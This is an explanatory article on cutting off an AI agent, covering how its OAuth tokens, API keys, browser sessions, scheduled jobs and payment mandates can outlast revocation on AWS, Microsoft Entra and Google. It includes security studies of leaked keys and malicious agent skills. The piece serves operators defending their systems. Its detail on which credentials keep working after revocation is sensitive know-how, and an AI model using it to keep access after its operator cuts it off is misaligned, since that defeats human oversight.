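# Long-lived credentials, scheduled jobs and standing payments that outlast the revocation of an AI agent

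## What it means to cut off an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, online accounts and payments. Its operator, the person or organisation it acts for, may want to cut it off for an ordinary reason, such as a finished project or a change of supplier, or for an urgent one, such as the theft of its credentials. After the model is switched off, the agent usually still holds permissions in several computer systems, some of which belong to other companies, and jobs or payments it set up may continue without further instruction. These permissions, jobs and payments end in different ways and at different times.

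The example here is a small company with an office agent that reads the company's mail, calls a cloud service that stores and processes files, and pays for a monthly subscription to a market-data site. The agent has also scheduled a sales report, which a company server produces at two every morning, whether or not the agent is running.

### Credentials, jobs and mandates

The mail provider opens the mailbox only to a caller with a credential, meaning data that a service accepts as proof that the caller may act. One system, the issuer, grants the credential and records whether anyone has revoked it. Another, the verifier, receives the credential with a request and decides whether to carry the request out. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), a widely used standard for delegating access to programs, describes a person who wants a printing service to print photos from a photo-sharing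 site. Instead of giving the printing service her password, she logs in at a server that the photo site trusts, and that server gives the printing service a separate credential. The server is the issuer, and the photo site is the verifier. One company may run both, and one issuer may serve many verifiers.

Hardt gives revocation as one reason for this design. When outside programs hold a user's own password, the user cannot shut out one of them without shutting out all of them.

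The office agent holds two credentials for the mailbox, an access token and a refresh token. It sends the access token with each request. This token carries limited permissions and usually works for minutes or hours. When it expires, the agent sends the longer-lived refresh token to the issuer, never to the mailbox, and receives a new access token without anyone asking the user again. If an administrator cancels only the access token, the agent can use the refresh token to get another.

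The cloud service uses an API key, a secret string that identifies a program to a service and often has no expiry date. *Manage access keys for IAM users*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a typical key with two parts, an identifier and a secret, which a program uses to sign its requests. AWS classes these keys as long-term credentials that do not expire and advises customers to use temporary credentials instead.

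The nightly sales report is a scheduled job, which is a stored instruction that a computer runs at set times or when some event occurs. The subscription uses a payment mandate, which is advance permission for a payee or an agent to take payments without fresh approval each time. In the example, the data site keeps the company's card details and charges the card every month. Newer mandates are designed with agents as users. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, describes a Google protocol in which the user signs a general instruction. The agent may later approve a specific purchase on the user's behalf, provided that the purchase meets the signed conditions exactly.

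### Why one order is not enough

An instruction to "revoke the agent" covers at least five acts. In the example, nobody is in a position to perform all of them.

| Act | Who performs it | What can still happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the model | Whoever runs the agent program | Anyone with a copy of the credentials can use them; the sales report runs; the data site charges the card |
| Disable the agent's identity | The company's identity provider, the system that holds its staff and program accounts | Outside services may go on accepting keys and tokens that they check for themselves |
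| Invalidate the credentials | The mail provider for the tokens, the cloud company for the API key | The sales report runs under the server's own account |
| Delete the scheduled job | The administrator of the company's server | A run that has already started may finish |
| Cancel the payments | The data site, or the bank or card company | A charge already in the payment system may go through |

Larger organisations divide the work further. *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft published through the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, describes managing agent identities as a set of functions. One component may perform them all, or an organisation may split them among identity providers, services that create and delete accounts, issuers, policy engines and the components that enforce decisions at run time.

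The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own rights from those it borrows from a user. The office agent might store files under its own rights and read mail under an employee's. If the employee withdraws permission, the agent can no longer read the mail but can still store files. The paper also recommends that revoking a delegation should invalidate every further delegation made from it, such as one to a helper agent. This is advice to builders, and an operator cannot assume that any particular system follows it.

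Success messages from several of these systems can all be accurate and still mislead. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent puts a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. Its controller then requests cancellation and receives a confirmation, revokes the token that started the work, and sees the agent's process exit. But the queue had already accepted the message, so a remote worker can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a real transaction. The confirmation showed only that one endpoint had accepted the cancellation request, and the exit showed only that one process had ended, so neither showed whether the queued message had been cancelled.

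Deleting everything the agent ever touched is a poor remedy. In the same case, the remote worker also serves a second party under separate, still valid permission, so removing the worker would halt legitimate work. The company's report server raises the same problem on a small scale if the finance department runs payroll there.

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes making the clean-up automatic. The software that runs agents would follow fixed rules when it ends one: cancel outstanding tool requests, revoke tokens, close sessions and write a final audit record. If a request could not be cancelled, the software would record a compensating action or a repair plan. This would help a good deal with whatever the software has on record, but that may not include a card number the agent typed into a merchant's web page months ago.

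### What stays behind

What outlasts the order to cut off an agent falls into three kinds, which call for different remedies.

A credential that a verifier still accepts has an effect only when someone or something presents it. This could be the agent if it is still running somewhere, a restarted copy, a helper agent, or a thief. The credential becomes useless once every verifier refuses it.

A process that runs without the agent doesn't need anyone to present a credential to start it. tianpan.co's *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* (2026), a blog post, gives a hypothetical example. A user asks an agent for a weekly reminder to check a software integration. The agent adds an entry to cron, a common program for running jobs on a timetable, and the session closes. Six months later, the user has moved to another team and the integration no longer exists, but the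 job still runs every week. Somebody replaced its API key in April, so the job has outlasted the key it still uses. The opposite happens too, when an administrator deletes a job but leaves its key valid. Checking for leftover jobs therefore gives little information about leftover credentials, and vice versa.

The third kind is a promise that a third party may still act on. When the data site charges the company's card, it relies on permission it received earlier, and neither the agent nor any computer at the company does anything. Technical measures at the operator's end cannot stop the charge, which is why some writers turn to the law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that at common law a principal, the party for whom an agent acts, ends the relationship by revoking the agent's authority. It proposes a contractual "kill switch", a revocation document that would settle the legal standing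 of the agent's earlier acts and of anything it attempts afterwards. Such a document does not depend wholly on the agent's cooperation, which helps when a shutdown has to reach many helper agents one by one. However, a merchant that has not been notified of the revocation has no reason to turn down the next payment, and the company may then have to argue for a refund.

### Four parts of the delay

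The time between the decision to cut off an agent and the agent's last effect has four parts, and different people control them.

Cutting off an agent begins with a delay between the decision and the order, while somebody works out what the agent holds, whom to tell, and who has the authority to tell them. This delay may last minutes for a mailbox or months for a forgotten cron entry, and faster revocation will not shorten it.

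After a revocation order is issued, it has to reach every verifier, and the time this takes is the propagation delay. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) says that the issuer invalidates a token immediately, but that in practice some servers may have been notified while others have not.

Revoking an agent's access takes more steps than an administrator sees. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) count six stages in a system where agents reach their tools through gateways, which are checkpoints that keep their own copy of each agent's permissions. The issuer records the revocation, the sender queues a signed notice, a receiver acknowledges the notice, the receiver stores it, and every gateway installs a rule refusing the revoked access. The sixth stage is complete when no forbidden effect has occurred during a set observation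 period.

The argument for monitoring a revocation through to its last stage compares two runs that look identical through the fourth stage. In one, every gateway then refuses the agent. In the other, the notice fails to reach one gateway, which lets a call through. A monitor that checks only the first four stages must give both runs the same verdict, so it cannot certify either. This failure is easy to produce. In the main experiment, about half of all calls still went through when one of two receivers stored the notice but could not pass it on.

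The third part is the credential's remaining lifetime. A credential with an expiry date stops working on that date even if news of the revocation never reaches the verifier. This matters most for self-contained tokens, which are signed so that a verifier can check them without contacting the issuer.

Propagation and lifetime run side by side, so adding them together would overstate the delay. For a credential c at a verifier v, let p(c,v) be the time from the order until the news takes effect there, and let l(c) be the lifetime that the credential has left. The verifier stops accepting the credential at whichever comes first. The revocation window, the time from the order to the last request that any verifier still accepts, can then be at most

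W = max over all c and v of min( p(c,v), l(c) ).

An API key with no expiry date has an infinite l, so it works until the service learns that it has been revoked, and indefinitely if nobody informs the service. A self-contained token has an infinite p at a verifier that receives no news of revocation, so it stops working there only when it expires. The formula also assumes that the issuer has stopped accepting the refresh token. Otherwise the agent obtains a new access token and l starts again.

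Work already under way can also continue after the revocation window has closed. *HGC* (Majid, 2026) describes a design for keeping control of agents when an organisation changes supplier. A trusted host, never the agent, sends each request and holds a right to send it once. If revocation arrives before the host uses that right, the request is not sent. Once the host has used it, the right cannot be restored, and the request may already be on its way. The design has no reported implementation yet, but any system that acts on others has a point after which revocation may not stop a request. Majid also warns that a timeout does not prove the action failed. The supplier may have received the order and only the reply may be missing, so the operator has to ask the supplier.

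Suppose a thief has copied the office agent's credentials, and the company decides at 09:00 to cut the agent off. At 09:20 an administrator sends orders to the mail provider and the cloud company. By 09:21 all the cloud company's servers refuse the API key. The mail provider cancels the refresh token at once, but at 09:10 it had issued a self-contained access token valid for one hour, and the mailbox accepts that token until 10:10. Just before then the thief requests an export of the whole mailbox, which finishes at 10:25. The revocation window was 50 minutes, and the time from decision to last effect was 85 minutes. Nobody has yet given an order about the sales report or the subscription, so for those the first part of the delay, from decision to order, is still running.

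### Revoking access and removing the identity

Even a complete revocation may leave the agent's identity in place. South defines revocation as the immediate invalidation of an agent's active credentials, which ends its current session. De-provisioning is the formal and permanent removal of the identity itself, with all its access rights, from all systems. South distinguishes the two because a compromised identity that has only been revoked may keep its registration and trust relationships, which South calls a "dormant but persistent threat". In the example, the mail provider might cancel every token and still list the agent as an approved application that can receive new tokens.

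South describes de-provisioning inside a company as a series of steps. The identity provider deletes the agent's central record, which also invalidates the associated credentials. Ideally it does this through SCIM, a protocol for creating, changing and deleting accounts across many systems. The provider then notifies every outside domain that relies on it of the deletion. Those domains remove the agent from their access lists, and somebody transfers or shuts down whatever the agent owned. The process is simpler for consumers, who delete the agent or withdraw its permissions on the platform.

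The difference matters most for agents that work for a long time. South describes one that spends days or weeks setting up a new employee, ordering hardware from one department and enrolling the person in benefits with another. Tokens tied to a user's session do not last that long, so the agent needs a durable identity of its own, which a thief could use repeatedly. South considers token revocation inadequate in this case and calls for immediate removal across every connected system.

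The paper says that deletion must guarantee that the agent and its rights are purged everywhere, which is more a demand than a description of current practice. It also calls revocation across chains of delegated agents a largely unsolved problem, and a deletion order has to reach the same outside systems as a revocation order. Jablonski, Müller and colleagues compared several proposals for agent identity against five criteria drawn from the OpenID paper. None met all five, and the main shortcoming was the lack of fast de-provisioning that anyone could verify.

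De-provisioning also affects only what somebody has connected to the agent's identity. The company's server will cancel the sales report if its records list the agent as the job's owner. The data site holds a card number but has never dealt with the company's identity provider, so it receives no signal. De-provisioning should not delete the logs, because the Coalition for Secure AI requires organisations to be able to reconstruct which agents existed and what they did. After a theft, those logs may also be the only way to find the jobs and payments that remain.

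## API keys and other secrets with no expiry date

The office agent's key for the cloud service has no expiry date, but the company can disable or delete it with one command. It usually takes longer to find out which other programs use the key and whether they would break without it.

### How a key works

An administrator requests a key from a service. The service generates a random string and records which account it belongs to and what that account may do. With many services, the program using the key then sends the string with every request, and the service looks it up.

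With AWS, the program uses the secret half of its key to compute a signature for each request, then sends the signature and the key's identifier. AWS finds the matching secret in its own records, repeats the computation, and checks that the key is active and that its owner has permission for the request. Intercepting the request doesn't reveal the secret, but anyone who can read the file where the program keeps it can still learn it.

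AWS shows the secret only once, when it creates the key. An administrator who loses it has to create a new key, so most people save a copy straight away. AWS's *Secure access keys* recommends keeping the key in a credentials file or in environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. The credentials file is plain text, and anyone who copies the key from it gets the same access as the key's owner.

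### Why many keys never expire

A person whose login expires can log in again, but a program running unattended stops working when its key expires. Google Cloud's *Secure service account keys* warns that an expired key could cause an accidental outage, and advises customers to use keys without an expiry date for programs in live use. It recommends expiry dates for development work and temporary access. Service account keys have no expiry date by default, although an administrator can set a maximum lifetime for new ones.

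AWS prefers to automate the renewal of keys. According to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, a program can receive a temporary key and request another before it expires, provided that the program still has permission. On servers rented from AWS, the company's software does this automatically. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* says that these keys last between 15 minutes and 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours, so a forgotten one stops working on its own.

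Temporary keys remain valid until they expire, and a day and a half is too long to wait in an emergency. The administrator has to remove the permissions of the user or role from which the keys get their access. AWS checks those permissions at every request, so keys it has already issued stop working too, though this may take a few minutes.

Long-term keys remain common because many programs run outside the cloud provider's own servers, and some outside tools accept no other credential. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* reports that the share of AWS users with access keys more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. A "user" is an account in AWS's identity system and often belongs to a program. Datadog sells security monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but old keys are easy to count because AWS records each key's creation date.

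### Copies in files, code and agent memory

Deleting a key at the issuer disables every copy of it once the deletion has reached all of the issuer's servers. Researchers have measured this delay for deleted Google keys. Copies still complicate revocation, because any working program that reads one will break unless somebody gives it a new key first, and because people delete a copy and believe they have revoked the key.

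The best count of how many copies of a secret a machine holds comes from stolen data. In a campaign known as Shai-Hulud 2, attackers hid malicious code in software packages, and the code searched each machine that installed them for secrets. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian, which sells tools that find leaked secrets, analysed data stolen from 6,943 machines. It found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as configuration files, command-line settings and the output of software builds. The count of eight is probably too low, because the malicious code did not search agents' memory folders.

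Keys also spread through container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run and which companies copy to many servers. GitGuardian scanned images in registries that their owners had left open to the internet by mistake, and found secrets in 18% of them. Some owners later closed their registries, but in several cases the exposed credentials still worked.

An AI agent creates more places where a key can be stored. A key that a user pastes into a conversation may end up in the conversation history, logs, long-term memory, error messages and any code the agent writes (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026, *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*). If the agent restarts and loads the same memory, it has the key again, even if an administrator has wiped the original configuration file.

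Agents also pick up keys from the add-ons they use. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied "skills", packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability. They took a random sample of 17,022 from a public marketplace, searched the code, and ran suspicious skills in an isolated environment with fake credentials. They found 520 that leaked credentials, including 83 that were malicious. Of the skills that leaked through carelessness, 352 exposed credentials in their output, mostly through test messages that developers had forgotten to remove. Ordinary software sends such messages to a screen or a log, but agent software feeds them to the model, and a user can then retrieve the key by asking for it.

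Developers had also written keys directly into the code of 107 skills, some of which were among the 352. After Chen and colleagues reported the problem, most developers fixed it, but the same keys remained in more than 50 independent copies that other people had made of the code. A key in one of those copies is still dangerous unless the developer revoked it as well as deleting it from the original.

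Many skills run with the full access of the user's account, so they can read the AWS credentials file and environment variables. An agent may therefore have used keys that nobody deliberately gave it, and a list of the keys issued to the agent would not include them.

### Keys on tool servers

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI models to tools. A tool server receives the agent's request and carries it out, often using its own key for the outside service.

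*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live remote MCP servers by searching internet-wide scans and contacting each candidate. About 29% required an API key or another fixed token, and 30% used OAuth, the standard Hardt describes. The other 41% let any caller use their tools. Most of the open servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records. Revoking an agent's credential does not cut the agent off from an open server, because the server does not require one. The operator has to close the server or block the agent's route to it.

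Tool servers' keys are often poorly protected. In 2025, GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files in public GitHub repositories, and 2,117 of them worked when the company checked. It partly blames official setup guides, which tell users to put the key in the settings file. Users then publish that file with their code. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) describes servers published with a working key for a commercial AI model in their code.

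Kenney and colleagues propose that the agent should never hold a key. The agent names the connection it wants, such as "GitHub", and a trusted component outside the agent adds the key to the request. An operator could then remove one agent's connection and leave the key in place for other programs. The researchers work for Corvic AI, which makes such a product. They tested it with 16 checks, all of which passed. The agent's code could use GitHub but did not find the key in its files or settings, and the component did not send the key to unrelated sites. They call their evaluation small and leave the timing of key replacement to future work.

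### Shared keys, missing owners and keys the agent made

If the company's backup program uses the same cloud key as the office agent, deleting the key stops both. AWS recommends a separate key for each application for this reason, and so that the logs show which application did what. After a theft, the logs for a shared key mix the agent's requests with all the others.

Far more than two programs can share a key. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched 10 million websites for working keys. Of the exposures they counted, 3,752 came from one outside supplier's script, which loaded the same key on every site that used it. Only the supplier can revoke that key, and doing so may break the script's feature on all of those sites.

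Even a key that only one program uses can be hard to delete if nobody knows whose it is. An administrator can look up in AWS which account a key belongs to, which user in that account holds it, and when it was last used. But the user may be called something like "reports-2", and the person who set it up may have left. One website owner told Demir and colleagues that a former developer had exposed the company's credentials, and that the current site had the same fault because the company built it from a copy of the old code.

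An agent can also use its AWS key to create another, if the key has the necessary permission. AWS activates the new key immediately and assigns it to the same user unless the request names a different one. An agent told to set up a backup script might reasonably create a key this way. If an administrator later deletes only the agent's original key, the second one keeps working.

AWS allows each user at most two keys, so the administrator can easily list the user's keys and delete them. The limit doesn't help if the agent could also create new users, each with two keys of its own. It is safer not to give an agent permission to create users or keys in the first place. AWS's *How IAM users can manage their own access keys* describes the right to manage one's own keys as something an administrator grants, so an agent need not have it. If the agent could create users or keys, the administrator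 should search the logs for all those it created.

### How long exposed keys keep working

No study has measured how long operators take to revoke the keys of agents they have decided to cut off. The closest evidence is about keys that their owners exposed in public, which there is at least as much reason to revoke.

GitGuardian scans public code on GitHub for secrets and checks many of them with the relevant service to see whether they work. In January 2026 it retested secrets that had been valid in 2022, and more than 64% were still valid, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. The figure for secrets found in 2025 was 77%. These figures suggest that owners who do not revoke a key in the first months seldom do so later, although the groups may differ in other ways.

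GitGuardian benefits from alarming numbers, and its report does not give the size of the 2022 sample. The sample excludes secrets that the company cannot test and those revoked before the first check, so 64% is not the share of all leaked keys that still work. GitGuardian considers about 10% of valid secrets low-risk, for instance because they only give access to a test system. Developers' ignorance of leaks only partly explains why secrets stay valid, since the company emails developers when it finds a secret in their code, and sent 2.5 million such alerts in 2025.

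Academic researchers Demir and colleagues found a similar pattern using a different method. Using data from September 2025, they examined websites as a browser would load them, looking for keys to 14 services where a harmless request could show whether a key worked. They confirmed 1,748 working keys, including some belonging to a major international bank. Older copies of the same pages showed that the keys had been public for 12 months on average, and some for five years.

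The researchers then warned the owners by email and checked again every day for two weeks. Exposures on the sites fell by half, from 1,405 to 706, but working keys fell by only about a quarter, from 1,175 to 865. After 172 days, 660 keys still worked, 56% of the original total. Many owners had removed the key from the page but left it active, so anyone who had saved the page could still use it.

Demir and colleagues suggest that some owners thought removing the key was enough, while others used it elsewhere and found revoking it too burdensome. A few owners defended leaving their keys in public. One said that their key could only add data to a single stream and that a safer design would not be worth it. Several others made similar claims, but their keys had wider permissions than they knew.

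Owners revoked 55% of the AWS keys within two weeks, but only one Telegram key and one key for the link-shortening service Bitly. Both studies cover people who had already been careless with a key. A company that has decided to cut off an agent may well act faster, but it will still face the problem of shared keys.

### Replacing keys on a schedule

Rotation means replacing a key regularly, whether or not anyone suspects a theft. AWS's *How do I securely manage IAM access keys?* recommends doing so at least every 90 days. Ilac sets out the usual steps on the AWS Security Blog. The administrator creates a second key, moves every application to it, and makes the old key inactive. If everything still works, the administrator deletes the old key. Deactivating the old key first lets the administrator reactivate it if something breaks, which is impossible after deletion.

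Rotation limits how long a stolen key works. If a company replaces its key every R days and leaves the old one active for d more days, a thief can use a copy for at most R + d days. With a 90-day schedule and a week's overlap, that is 97 days. A thief who steals the key at a random point in the 90 days can use it for 52 days on average. This is much less than four years, but still far too long in an emergency, when the company has to replace the key at once.

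The limit holds only if the thief cannot get the new key. If the office agent reads its key from a shared file and the administrator puts the new key there, the agent regains access. To cut off the agent, the company has to give the new key to every program except the agent, then disable the old key.

Companies often stop before that last step. As long as the old key stays active, d keeps growing and rotation has only added a second working key. GitGuardian attributes this to fear of breaking things, because keys are built into software, copied between projects and shared with suppliers, so the easiest choice is to do nothing. AWS's record of when a key was last used can mislead administrators. A key used by a program that runs once a quarter can look abandoned for months. A thief's requests also make an old key look as if some forgotten program still needs it, so the administrator may leave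 it active.

Such difficulties have led some engineers to reject fixed keys for agents altogether. API Evangelist's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* summarises a March 2026 proposal to the IETF from engineers at AWS and three other companies. They call fixed keys an "antipattern", meaning a common but bad solution, because anyone with a copy can use them, they do not identify the agent using them, and they are hard to replace in practice. The engineers propose giving agents short-lived credentials with an explicit expiry date.

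## OAuth tokens, cached sessions and access passed to sub-agents

An access token that expires after an hour avoids many of the problems of a permanent key. But a program can usually renew the token without anyone's approval, so an administrator who cancels the token but not the program's ability to renew it leaves the agent with access.

### From consent to access token

Suppose the office agent needs to read an employee's mail. Its developer has already registered it with the mail provider's issuer. Google, for example, gives each registered program an identifier, and programs that run on a server also get a secret.

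The agent sends the employee's browser to the issuer's consent page with a list of the permissions it wants, which OAuth calls scopes. The employee logs in, unless the browser already has a session with the issuer, and approves the list. The issuer sends the browser back to the agent with a code, which the agent exchanges for an access token and a refresh token. Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps* describes a protection against anyone who intercepts the code. The agent picks a random value at the start and gives the issuer only a scrambled form of it. It must reveal the value itself when it hands in the code, so someone who has only the code can't get the tokens.

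The issuer also records the grant behind the access and refresh tokens, including which permissions the employee gave the program. An administrator can cancel either token or the grant, with different results.

The employee's own login is separate from all of these. *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients*, a 2019 article on Google's cloud service, explains that the browser session only starts the process. After that, the session and the refresh token end independently, so signing out in the browser does not sign out the agent.

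Microsoft ties each refresh token to a user and a program but not to a particular resource, so an agent that obtained one to read mail can also use it to access the company's files, if it has permission there. Each use produces a new refresh token, but Microsoft does not cancel the old one and instead asks the program to delete it securely. A copy in the agent's logs or memory can therefore keep working, by default for up to 90 days.

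### What a revocation request does

RFC 7009, the token revocation standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues, describes how a program asks the issuer to revoke a token. The program sends the issuer the token, an optional hint about whether it is an access or a refresh token, and its own credentials. The issuer checks the credentials, confirms that it issued the token to that program, and invalidates the token.

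The request therefore comes from the program that holds the token, which may be the agent the operator wants to stop. Lodderstedt and colleagues intended the standard for routine cleanup, such as when a user logs out or uninstalls an app, and say it is not generally meant to counter token theft. A thief has no reason to send the request. An operator who does not run the agent's software usually has to revoke the token through the issuer's own controls, such as an administrator's console.

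An issuer that follows the standard must be able to revoke refresh tokens, but only "should" be able to revoke access tokens. In internet standards, "should" allows exceptions for good reason. If the program submits a refresh token for revocation, an issuer that can revoke access tokens should also cancel all those from the same grant. If the program submits an access token, the issuer may cancel the refresh token too but doesn't have to, so submitting the refresh token is safer. If the issuer cannot revoke access tokens, the agent can keep using the one it has until it expires.

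The standard asks builders to keep the propagation delay short but sets no limit on it.

The issuer's reply is also weak evidence that a token has been cancelled. The issuer sends the same success code for a token it has cancelled and for a string that was never a valid token, on the reasoning that an invalid token is already harmless. An administrator's script that sends a truncated token could report success while the real one keeps working. Lane (2026), in *A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works*, warns against treating this reply as proof that anything has stopped. If the issuer replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the program must assume that the token still exists and may try again later.

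### Tokens that a verifier looks up or checks by itself

Some access tokens are random strings that carry no information, so a mailbox that receives one has to check with the issuer whether it is valid and what it permits. *Revoking Access*, a guide for developers, describes a simple version in which the issuer keeps its tokens in a database. Once an administrator deletes a token, the mailbox cannot find it and rejects the agent's next request.

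A self-contained token carries this information with it. Microsoft uses a common format with a header, a body and a signature. The body identifies the user, the service that should accept the token, the permissions and the expiry time. The issuer computes the signature with a private key, and the verifier checks it with a matching public key downloaded beforehand. Microsoft suggests checking for new public keys about once a day.

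When a request arrives, the verifier checks that the token's signature is valid, that the token is meant for this service and that it has not expired. It does not check with the issuer, so a revocation in the issuer's records does not change the result. In the example of the stolen mailbox credentials, the thief could therefore use the access token until 10:10, although the company sent its order at 09:20. If the mailbox had checked the token with the issuer on each request, it would have refused the thief as soon as the issuer recorded the revocation. Caching the issuer's answers would have brought back some of the delay.

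Lane, summarising an essay by Michał Piszczek, writes that a signature proves a trusted issuer made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the issuer still stands by it. The issuer cannot withdraw the signature from copies already in circulation, so a verifier can refuse a revoked token only if it has newer information than the token contains.

A system can send every verifier a list of cancelled token identifiers to store and check. Lodderstedt and colleagues left such arrangements to the builders of each system. A later draft proposed a common format for the lists, but it expired without becoming a standard, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)*, an article on tests by the security company ERNW.

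Despite this weakness, large services have reason to prefer self-contained tokens, because looking up each token means querying the issuer on every request. Microsoft considers this too much overhead at its scale.

### Up to 90 minutes at Microsoft

Microsoft's identity provider, Entra ID, shows how long the gap can be. Suppose an administrator suspects a theft, disables the employee's account and revokes the refresh tokens. According to Microsoft's *Revoke-EntraUserAllRefreshToken*, the revocation command resets a date in the user's record to the current time. Entra then rejects refresh tokens issued before that date, so the agent cannot obtain new access tokens.

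An ordinary access token that the agent already holds still works after an administrator orders revocation. Microsoft gives each token a random lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes so that programs do not all request new ones at once. According to Insinuator, access can therefore continue for up to 90 minutes after the order. Entra supports neither the OAuth standard for revoking tokens (RFC 7009) nor the standard method for looking up a token.

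If lifetimes are spread evenly over that range and the agent renews its token only when the old one expires, it keeps access for about 38 minutes on average after a revocation at a random moment. A thief with a copy of the refresh token can request a new access token every few minutes and nearly always have more than an hour left.

Some tokens last two hours, such as those for Teams when the customer does not use Conditional Access, Microsoft's system of rules about who may sign in and from where. *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens CM0077*, guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, tells administrators that they cannot revoke Microsoft 365 access tokens. That is no longer entirely true, because Microsoft notifies some of its services, including its mail service, of certain revocations if the program asked for a token that supports this.

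Longer token lifetimes would save work for programs but make theft more harmful. Under its *Token Lifetime Policy*, the UK Ministry of Justice refuses requests to extend tokens beyond an hour. It explains that if someone stole an eight-hour token, the ministry could not end the session before the token expired.

### Browser sessions

Some agents have no tokens of their own and work through a web browser, clicking on pages as a person would, so revoking an OAuth token does not stop them. South points out that these agents in effect impersonate the user and bypass the controls that companies have built for programs.

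Agents that control a web browser rely on session cookies. When a user logs in, the website gives the browser a cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again. The agent can then use the logged-in session, and a thief who copies the cookie may be able to continue that session on another machine.

According to Microsoft, a person who logs in to an outside application through Entra receives two cookies, one from Entra and one from the application. After an administrator disables the account, Entra will not confirm the user's identity again, but it cannot directly cancel the application's cookie. The application controls how often it sends the user back to Entra, and it might not do so while its own cookie is valid.

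To close this gap, Microsoft recommends that companies also remove the user's account from each outside application. Its tool for automating this typically runs every 20 to 40 minutes. If an application cannot connect to the tool, someone has to remove the account by hand. If the office agent had been using a browser to read a supplier's order page, the supplier might have to end the session.

Google's controls are separated in a similar way. An administrator can reset a user's sign-in cookies, which signs the user out of browsers and mobile devices but, according to Google, not out of apps such as Google Drive for desktop. An operator who does not know how an agent got into an account therefore has to both end its browser sessions and revoke its OAuth grants.

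### Temporary cloud credentials

On AWS, a program can take on a role, a named set of permissions, and receive temporary keys for a session. Ilac says a session lasts one hour by default and up to 12 hours. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* confirms that nobody can revoke the keys themselves, so an administrator has to change the role's permissions instead.

Removing all the role's permissions would stop every program that uses it, including any that an administrator starts later. AWS therefore offers a way to shut out only the sessions that already exist. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that attaches a new rule to the role. The rule refuses every action if

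time of issue < T,

where T is a cut-off about 30 seconds after the administrator presses the button.

The extra 30 seconds allow for the time the rule takes to reach all of AWS's regions. Suppose the administrator presses the button at 09:20:00, and ten seconds later a thief renews the session in a region that does not have the rule yet. A cut-off at 09:20:00 would not block the renewed session, because it would count as a new one, but with the cut-off at 09:20:30, AWS refuses it as soon as the rule reaches that region.

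Legitimate programs also lose their sessions, but they can start new ones after the cut-off. The agent can too if it still has the right to take on the role, so the administrator should remove that right before ending the sessions. AWS also lets administrators write a rule against a single session, which doesn't affect the role's other users.

The rule does not affect requests that a program signs with a long-term key, because those requests do not carry a time of issue. If the office agent used its permanent API key for some tasks and a temporary session for others, pressing the button would end only the session.

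AWS's *Revoke user access*, which covers AWS's central login service for staff, tells administrators to keep a rule denying access in place for at least 12 hours, because a session that is still running regains access if the rule is removed sooner. Administrators also have to stop the session before disabling the user. If they disable the user first, they can't stop the session from the login service's console until they enable the user again, and they then have to disable the user a second time.

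AWS and Entra both use a cut-off date. AWS checks it on every request a program makes, but Entra checks it only when a program requests a new access token, so existing access tokens keep working after the cut-off.

### Passwords, suspensions and uninstalled apps

People who suspect an intruder often change their password. Whether this cuts off an agent connected through OAuth depends on the issuer's rules, because the agent uses a token and never had the password.

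At Microsoft, whether a refresh token survives a password change depends on how the employee logged in and what sort of program holds the token. If the employee logged in with the password, Microsoft revokes the refresh tokens of programs on the employee's own devices. Tokens from a login without a password survive, as do those of "confidential clients", programs that can keep a secret of their own, usually because they run on a server.

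An agent that a supplier hosts will often be a confidential client, so an employee who changes their password will not shut it out, and may not realise this. A password reset by an administrator in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin centre revokes the agent's refresh token, but the same reset in the Azure portal does not. The administrator can instead revoke all of the user's refresh tokens, which works for every type of client. For a guest user, only the organisation that manages the guest's account can do this.

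Whether changing a Google password revokes a token depends on what the token gives access to. Under Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, a new password ends the access and refresh tokens of apps that can read the user's mail. But programs built with Apps Script, Google's tool for automating tasks, keep their access even if they read mail. A mail program already connected through IMAP, a common mail protocol, can continue until its access token expires, usually within an hour.

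Changing an employee's Google password will probably not cut off an agent that can read the employee's files but not their mail. According to Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026), a software supplier's summary of Google's documentation, a password change invalidates a refresh token only if the token includes Gmail permissions.

Suspending the whole account may cut off an agent only temporarily. Nudge Security, which sells tools for managing outside apps, warns that when a company reactivates a suspended Google account, the account's OAuth grants become active again. A company might reactivate an account to recover a former employee's files, and an agent that the employee had connected could then resume reading them. Nudge Security advises deleting the grants explicitly.

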